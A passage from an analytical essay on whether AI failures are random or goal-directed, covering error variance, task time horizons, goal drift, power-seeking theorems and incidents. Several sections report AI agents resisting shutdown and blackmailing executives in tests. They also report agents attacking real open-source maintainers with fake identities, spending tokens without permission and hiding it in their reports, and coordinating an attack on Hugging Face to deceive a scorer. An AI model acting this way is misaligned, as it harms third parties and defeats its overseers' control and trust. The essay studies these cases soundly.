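Variance can also be a sign of skill. Another commenter points out that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors makes different moves in identical situations, and an observer who expected one correct move would call most of those moves noise.

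### Bias from badly chosen targets

The researchers divide bias itself into two parts:

bias = gap between the model's behaviour and its training target + gap between the training target and what people intended

The first gap should shrink as models become more capable, but the second won't necessarily. If developers reward the login agent whenever the login test passes, a highly capable agent might rewrite the test every time. Almost all of its error would then be bias.

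In the experiments, the target was the correct answer or working code, and the researchers don't think these targets were meaningfully wrong. The results therefore mostly describe failures to reach a good target. The researchers accept that badly specified training could make bias dominate in capable models, and they want more research on this. They still predict that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably not serve any stable goal. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because the scoring on many real jobs is flawed.

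The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect random failures. A language model that writes or acts moves through an enormous space of possible states, and almost none of the systems that could do this optimise a fixed objective. One objection in the critique is that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One of the researchers agreed, and said this supports the argument because developers have to work hard for every useful property. Developers are working hard to make agents that complete long tasks, but the researcher answered that this work reduces the total error without specifically targeting its consistent or random part.

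### A change of wording

Much of the anger in the discussion was about the word "coherence". One commenter compared the paper to an old habit in AI research of using an everyday word for a technical measure and then announcing discoveries about the everyday thing. One of the researchers conceded that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher said the paper had not studied two other kinds of coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run are connected. The researcher also admitted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

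The original abstract called the measure "incoherence" and said that larger models could be "more incoherent". The revised paper calls it "error-incoherence", though its abstract still uses "incoherence" in places. The new name makes the measure harder to confuse with preference consistency, since a model could rank its options perfectly and still make scattered mistakes in carrying out the best one.

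Even the narrower term may be too broad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### Averaging over runs

One remedy works on random errors whatever their cause. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same:

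error of an average over E runs = bias² + variance / E

If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging 16 runs cuts the variance to 0.005 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.025. Error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 80% to 20%. Most of the remaining error comes from bias, so it would recur if the 16 runs were repeated.

This weakens the prediction that advanced AI will remain a hot mess, because developers can make AI more consistent by using more computation. The researchers reply that averaging is usually impractical for agents, since an agent can't send an email 16 times and average the results. But an agent could propose its next command 16 times and run only the one it proposed most often. That would reduce random mistakes in choosing commands, but it wouldn't undo a bad command the agent had already run.

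Voting across runs could also weaken whatever protection disorder provides. A vote would usually eliminate a wrong goal that appears in one run out of 16, but it would keep one that appears in most runs and remove the scattered mistakes that might have interfered with it.

### How long the tasks have become

While researchers argued about error incoherence, models became able to complete much longer tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes at a 50% success rate. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

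METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

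A model with a 50% time horizon of a week succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person a week, though the model may work much faster. This doesn't mean that it can replace an employee for a week. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of only about five hours.

The choice of tasks also matters, because METR's original tasks had clear results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

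The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the figures for software research are misleading. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. He adds that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI can complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but it doesn't suggest that agents are getting worse at long tasks, since the task length he cites also rose.

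### Vending machines and drifting goals

METR's tasks end when the work is finished. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs, instead has models keep a simulated vending machine business going. Each model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock and sets prices. Each step is easy, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. In its worst run, it finished with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee as a crime to the FBI. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up.

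This looks very much like a hot mess, because the same model in the same situation sometimes made a good profit and sometimes collapsed. Later models did better in *Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025. It simulates a year of business and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Higher averages suggest fewer ruinous runs, but a model with a high average may still have had one.

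An agent can keep working sensibly while gradually departing from its original goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then pressuring them to pursue another. All the models drifted to some extent, though the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the context got longer.

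*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found that most resisted the pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many drifted too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

Drift of this kind can involve both halves of the error formula. An agent may make its first wrong trade by chance, which would appear as variance between runs. If it then treats that trade as a precedent, every later trade in the run will be wrong in the same way. A random mistake can therefore become a consistent policy, and a longer task allows more time for this to happen.

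### How both trends can be true

A commenter on the critique asks how agents could be getting less coherent while the whole industry is competing to keep them coherent for longer. Both are possible because a time horizon depends on how often a model fails, while error incoherence depends on whether it fails in the same way each time.

For example, if we again assume a constant chance of a fatal mistake per hour of work, GPT-5's 214-minute horizon implies about an 18% chance of failure on a one-hour task, and Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon implies about 4%. If failures are purely random, error incoherence on that task is one minus the failure rate, so it rises from 82% to 96%. The newer model fails much less often, and its remaining failures are harder to predict.

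Better error correction can let an agent complete longer tasks without making its individual steps more reliable. The login agent that chose a good next step 95% of the time, and couldn't recover from a bad one, finished a 40-step job about 13% of the time. If it learned to repair four out of five bad steps, only 1% of its steps would be uncorrected errors, and it would finish the job about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). It would still choose bad steps as often as before, and the ones it failed to repair would still be random.

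Ordinary debugging probably also makes the remaining errors mostly random over time. Developers can easily find, reproduce and train away a mistake that a model makes on every run, but they may miss one that appears in one run out of a thousand. The exceptions are consistent errors that developers don't see as errors because the behaviour earns a high score.

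## Cases in which trained systems broke limits to reach a goal

In July 2026, language models broke into a company's servers during a test their developer had set up. Such a break-in takes many correct steps in a row, so a system that fails at random is unlikely to manage it. Omohundro predicted that an ideal agent would resist shutdown, gather resources and ignore other people's interests whenever this helped it reach its goal. Experiments and incidents since 2025 include apparent examples of all three behaviors.

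These cases have different implications for future systems depending on why the models acted as they did. A model might have a goal of its own, such as staying in operation, that persists across tasks. It might have no such goal but pursue its assigned task with little regard for anything else, which we can call *task fixation*. Or it might be imitating fiction about machines that turn on their owners, because its situation resembles those stories.

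The explanations predict different behaviour. A lasting goal should affect behaviour in unrelated tasks, including ones that don't require any rule-breaking. Task fixation should be worst when the task is blocked and end when the task ends. Imitation should depend on details that make the situation resemble the plot of a story.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model chooses a harmful action by itself. In the best-known experiment, the model managed email for a fictional company and had a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model could accept the shutdown or try to prevent it by threatening to reveal the affair.

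Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the plans of the company deploying it. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't stop it.

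Some models used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals did not conflict with the company's. This is the best evidence in the experiments that these models have a lasting goal of surviving. But the scenario also resembles a thriller, with a guilty secret, a deadline and only one effective way out. If a language model simulates characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, it may have written what the machine in such a story would do.

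In one of Anthropic's measurements, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. So the model wasn't just playing along with an obvious test. The figures don't rule out that it was imitating a character in a story, though, because such a character would also take the story to be real.

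Anthropic wrote in its post that the harmful behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning" (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). It also said it knew of no such case in real use.

### Shutdown before the last question

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a simpler test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research ran in 2025. Models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

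In the worst condition, a model sabotaged the shutdown 97% of the time. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit task fixation best. Without the extra sentence, these models had a job to finish and a script that would prevent them from finishing it, and nobody had told them which mattered more. One sentence about priorities should not have been enough to overcome a strong drive to stay switched on. Grok 4's result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, but it could have been protecting either itself or its unfinished questions. Announcing the shutdown after the last question would help separate these explanations, because a model that still resisted would have no work left to protect.

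*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 are evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes three claims: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will probably do so too, and some future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The Palisade tests support the first claim. The third needs much more evidence, since a model that skips a shutdown script to answer another question may behave quite differently when the stakes are clear.

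### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to form sentences until his trainer studied the recordings and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that work with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. It argues that researchers in both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for.

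The criticism applies only partly to the 2025 experiments, which reported rates over many runs and varied the prompts to see what affected the behaviour. It applies more to how Anthropic interpreted its results. The phrase "deliberate strategic reasoning" implies that the reasoning caused the action, but a model's written reasoning shows only what text it produced before acting. The email scenario also left the model so few options that it may have prompted the behaviour, as Nim's teachers prompted his signs.

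Some later studies were more careful. Arghal and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared how their agent behaved on matched grids with and without a useless key that tended to attract it. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it. A researcher who had watched the agent only when it needed the key to open a locked door would have seen it pursue an instrumental goal but missed its attraction to keys it didn't need.

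Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for sabotage in a more realistic setting. They had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and checked whether the models undermined safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help, giving reasons such as concern about taking part in their own training. An open refusal can still hinder a developer, but the developer can respond to it.

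### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

Both *Lessons from a Chimp* and the sabotage study came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, the institute's own tests produced behaviour that they had not been designed to provoke. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents had to retrieve protected data from simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none.

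In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the person who approved changes. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The conditions encouraged it. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the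 internet. These conditions don't fully explain the conduct, because some agents acted this way despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left. Everything it left was useful for the same assignment, so this behavior is weak evidence of any further goal, such as loyalty to other AI systems.

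### Telling the model that its target was real

The agents may have thought that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In that case, the fake identities would be closer to role-play than to deception. In October, AISI tested this possibility by giving Mythos 5 a summary of events up to the attack, then either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, the summary made clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test.

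According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this information didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model could agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out. Its reasoning often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, and never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards letting the model continue its approach.

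This makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. The model may have treated the correction as another part of the exercise, but the one-sided mistakes suggest that the belief in a simulation was mostly a justification for the attack.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record. Kumari (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Only about a fifth of Mythos 5's original runs included any unsanctioned action. Whether a run went wrong was therefore partly chance, but the model behaved fairly predictably once a run had reached that point. Error incoherence, which compares separate runs, would not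 capture that consistency.

These tests provide much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, since they change one fact at a time, count the results and compare models. They can't show whether Mythos 5 would do something similar without a task, because every replay began in the middle of one.

A smaller case suggests that the problem extends beyond hacking tests. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed some test tokens, a digital currency with no monetary value, to finish a programming job. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that when the usual sources failed, the model spent tokens from an account it had no permission to use, after reasoning that they were effectively abandoned. Its final report didn't mention where the tokens came from, and OpenAI discovered the incident only three months later. Nothing in the job resembled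 a story about a rebellious machine, so task fixation is the most natural explanation.

### A better-behaved model that attacks more often

AISI also simulated the summer's incidents, so that attacks could not reach real people. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to the publication Transformer, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the test's scope and created fake identities to deceive developers. An earlier AISI test found such behaviour in up to 12% of Astra's runs when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*.

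In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for how often each model went beyond its authorised target, 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. OpenAI cautions that models can sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits what such results show.

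Both sets of results could be accurate. Training may have taught Astra to respect limits in situations like those OpenAI tests, and AISI's simulation may have been too different for that training to carry over. The CoinRun program failed in a similar way, having learned a rule that worked on the levels it had seen. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who suspects that OpenAI is playing "whack-a-mole" with particular behaviours and leaving the underlying drives in place.

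The higher frequency for Astra doesn't prove that it is more willing to attack than Sol. An attack like this takes many steps, so a more capable model might get further even if it were no more inclined to try. That possibility isn't very reassuring, since a successful attack does the same damage whether willingness or skill made it more likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident took place earlier in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, some for days, on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that other methods would fail. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so OpenAI had accidentally given many agents an impossible task.

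METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident that OpenAI let outside investigators study. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July, one with an impossible task found a place where others could read its messages and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to its servers and shared private data from them on the message board. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

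The agents had worked out early how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags.

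METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
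| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that some of their work was misleading. Still, the emphasis on the scorer matches what the agents in the attack wrote to each other and what they spent their time on.

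### Why the agents joined

Task fixation explains most of this. The agents concentrated on getting a passing score, and because the tasks were impossible, they kept looking for new ways to get one. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

It doesn't explain why agents helped others at their own expense. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated to end its run early, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another prepared a similar experiment but cancelled it after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

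These calculations look much like expected utility maximisation, but the agents didn't protect themselves as Omohundro's robot does. An agent that accepts the end of its own run doesn't have personal survival as its overriding goal. It could still share a goal with its copies, since a maximiser would sacrifice one copy if that helped the others enough. But many agents joined the attack without any clear idea of how it would help, which would be unlikely if they were calculating how to reach a shared goal. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so a simpler explanation is that they may have carried that habit into a situation where nobody wanted it.

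There was also little sign that the agents were secretly plotting against people. They rarely reasoned about how to hide from humans, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. But they often tried to get past automatic checks, and at least 7% of the records METR studied contained small falsifications that appeared to test a way to fool the scorer. METR also found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them did.

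Imitation probably helped the attack grow, though not in the same way as in the blackmail experiment, since the ExploitGym instructions contained no story about a machine uprising. Once the board was full of messages about sacrifice and the "collective", each new agent read a record of many others doing the same thing. In the stock-trading experiments on goal drift, a similar record was enough to lead many models away from their assigned goal.

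The agents' scruples were just as uneven. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another vetoed it as social engineering, although the agents were in the middle of a large hacking campaign. A maximiser that cared only about its score would have weighed the email by its chance of success. These agents seem to have had a stronger rule against deceiving people by email than against breaking into servers.

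### How a small goal did wide damage

Each agent had a narrow task that would end within days. The damage spread because a way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly all of the agents, even though their practice programs differed. Hundreds of agents therefore had the same reason to seek information and login details. This is the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom predicted for instrumental goals, except that the final goals here were just passing scores on separate exercises.

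Sharing made the group far more capable than its members. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a company's systems. An agent working alone will almost certainly fail. If they all share what they find, and their chances are independent, the chance that they all get in is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them made a breakthrough and others posted it. Participation rose to more than 90% within hours.

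The work also continued after the agents doing it had stopped. The agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and more time, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Agents had used such message boards in training since May. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and new agents had built another by 8 July. No agent needed to plan beyond its own run, because a tendency to look for other agents and the notes those agents had left were enough to restart the process.

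One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. A commenter on the post suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, but it doesn't make the attack less of a warning. Hugging Face had no part in the agents' tasks, and neither did the cloud customer whose rented system the agents took over and used for the attack.

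A short task also limits an agent only if the agent can finish it or give it up. The attack faded on 12 July because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Some of those agents noticed they had lost access, and at least two decided to wait for it to come back.

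## Whether imperfect rationality limits the harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from ideally rational. Many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help, yet together they broke into the company's servers. This counts against the third premise of the limited-danger argument, which holds that systems fail in narrower ways if they aren't expected utility maximisers. A more general test is how much of the mathematical case for power-seeking depends on the agent being rational.

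### Why most goals favour open options

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a hallway from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each of the four end states a random value. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best one is behind the right door three times in four. If the left door stands for being switched off, an ideal agent will usually avoid it.

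Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this for ideal agents. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they work out how well an ideal agent could do from there and average the answer over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

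V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is the average value of the best end state the agent can still reach, which is 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right.

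The proof works by swapping values. If an assignment of values makes the left end state the best, swapping its value with that of a right-hand end state makes the right door the better choice. Every assignment that favours the left door therefore has a counterpart that favours the right, so a majority of assignments can never favour the left door. The argument covers every rearrangement of any given set of values, so the values don't need to be random. "Most reward functions" in the theorem means most of these rearrangements.

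Shutdown fits the pattern because researchers often model it as a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions would lead a far-sighted ideal agent to avoid it. Similarly, most reward functions would make Pac-Man avoid a nearby ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

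The result depends on the agent looking ahead. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and each door leads to only one next state, so random values favour the two doors equally often. AI Impacts similarly argues that someone who mostly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

Even a far-sighted ideal agent doesn't always take the action that brings more power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which that action has only a one-in-three chance of being the best choice. Similarly, a railway hub may have trains to three cities, while a direct train reaches two of them sooner. The hub offers more options, but it is a detour two times in three for a traveller who is equally likely to prefer any of the three cities.

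### Choosers that make mistakes

Now suppose the agent with the two doors is unreliable. It heads for the best end state 60% of the time and otherwise flips a coin between the doors. It goes right with probability

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

so the tendency is weaker but still there.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent doesn't have to be optimal, or even close to it, to tend to seek power. Their result relies on *retargetability*, which means that changing some setting of the decision procedure redirects it from one outcome to another. The setting could be a utility function or a dial. In one of their examples, a dial has six positions, and Pac-Man walks into the ghost only when the dial points to 1. Their theorem says that if each setting that leads to one outcome has n counterparts of its own that lead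 to another, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second outcome as to the first.

Applied to the two doors, with random values, different decision rules give these results:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the right door |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best end state | 75% |
| Picks the best end state 60% of the time, otherwise flips a coin between doors | 65% |
| Picks the best end state 60% of the time, otherwise picks an end state at random | 75% |
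| Always picks the worst end state | 75% |
| Always takes the left door | 0% |

An agent's rationality has surprisingly little effect here on how often it goes to the right. An agent that reliably seeks the worst result goes to the right as often as an ideal one, because three of the four end states are on that side. Only the agent that always goes left, which Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn, has no tendency towards the larger set of end states.

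The second and third rows differ because the agent makes its mistakes at different points. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. The difference grows with the number of turns. Suppose reaching the right-hand end states takes 20 correct turns in a row, and the agent has a 40% chance of flipping a coin at each turn. It then has an 80% chance of getting each turn right, but only about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right (0.8²⁰). Clumsy execution therefore protects much more against a long strategy than a single choice between doors suggests, unless the agent can notice and correct a wrong turn.

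Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a training method can explore those rooms, the player it trains stays in the first room when the key earns more reward and leaves when the sword does, so changing the rewards retargets the player. An older method called DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever the reward, so it can't be retargeted this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are usually more retargetable. If so, the harmlessness of weak systems tells us little about strong ones, because weak systems, like DQN in this game, are limited only by lack of skill.

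The same game also offers some support for the limited-danger argument. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If a system's settings determine its action regardless of where that action leads, the player will die under most settings. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of system less worrying but also less useful. So a learned system has a general tendency to keep its options open only if training leads it to choose actions for their results. The Sokoban network, which found a way around a new wall, comes closer to choosing this way than the CoinRun program, which kept heading for the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else.

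### Useful power and catastrophic power

Neither theorem establishes how far an agent would go. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the arguments support only the first.

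Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Whether an agent's other goals stop it from doing harm depends on how much weight it gives them. Suppose robbing the bank achieves 10 units of progress on an agent's task and does 100 units of harm. If the agent weighs harm and progress equally, the robbery scores 10 − 100 = −90, and the agent doesn't do it. If it gives harm a twentieth of the weight of progress, the robbery scores 10 − 5 = 5, and the agent goes ahead.

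Having several goals therefore protects people only if the system cares enough about those who would get hurt. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a machine that has a hundred terms in its utility function and is still dangerous. Thorstad accepts this and calls the dangerous case *catastrophic underweighting*, but he argues that it can't be inferred from ordinary imperfections in training. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals, strictly speaking, but that would not drive it to disempower anyone. He adds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the scale required for catastrophic underweighting.

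He also thinks that systems trained on human writing will understand morality too well to make crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He says any current language model could also explain why hoarding keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

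This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because a system can explain a mistake and still make it. Arghal and colleagues' agent, built on a language model, made detours for keys it didn't need. Mythos 5 could agree that an attack would hurt a real person and then continue it. Language models seem to understand harm easily, but whether one would rob the bank depends on how much that understanding affects its actions when it has a task to complete.

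### What counting goals can show

Thorstad's objection to the theorems themselves is more successful. Suppose he can help an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would prefer robbery if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options would greatly increase the number of ways to rearrange the values so that he prefers a crime, but it would hardly affect his chance of committing one.

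Developers don't pick reward functions at random either, so the 75% in the example of the two doors isn't a forecast. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but also say that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad adds a puzzle he calls Dreamland, in which engineers replace the off state with an enormous network of harmless states. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. By the counting argument, most goals would now favour going to Dreamland, so engineers would have an easy way to make agents safe. If that sounds absurd, it's because an intelligent agent would see all those states as much the same. In that case, the number of states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour before Dreamland was added.

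The example of the two doors has the same weakness. If the three states behind the right door are one room in three shades of paint, and the agent doesn't care about paint, the states all have the same value. The right door is then the better choice only half the time. To apply the theorem to a real system, someone has to decide which outcomes the system would treat as different, and that requires knowing something about its goals.

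His comparison with a well-brought-up person is weaker. It assumes that small changes in training don't produce very different values, but in language models they sometimes do. Narrow training on insecure code made models talk about harming people and taking over the world. A sensible starting point also doesn't determine what a system will do when its training left the goal ambiguous, as CoinRun did by rewarding "go right" and "get the coin" equally.

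The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises doubts even if desires are random. He finds that rational agents would then have some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open but doubts that it would lead to disempowering people, because getting rid of people leaves an agent with fewer others to interact with, and because wanting options isn't the same as wanting to make them as secure as possible.

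The second reason is better. An agent that people might switch off risks more by staying under their control than by losing their company, but it might still be satisfied with a reasonable chance of staying on.

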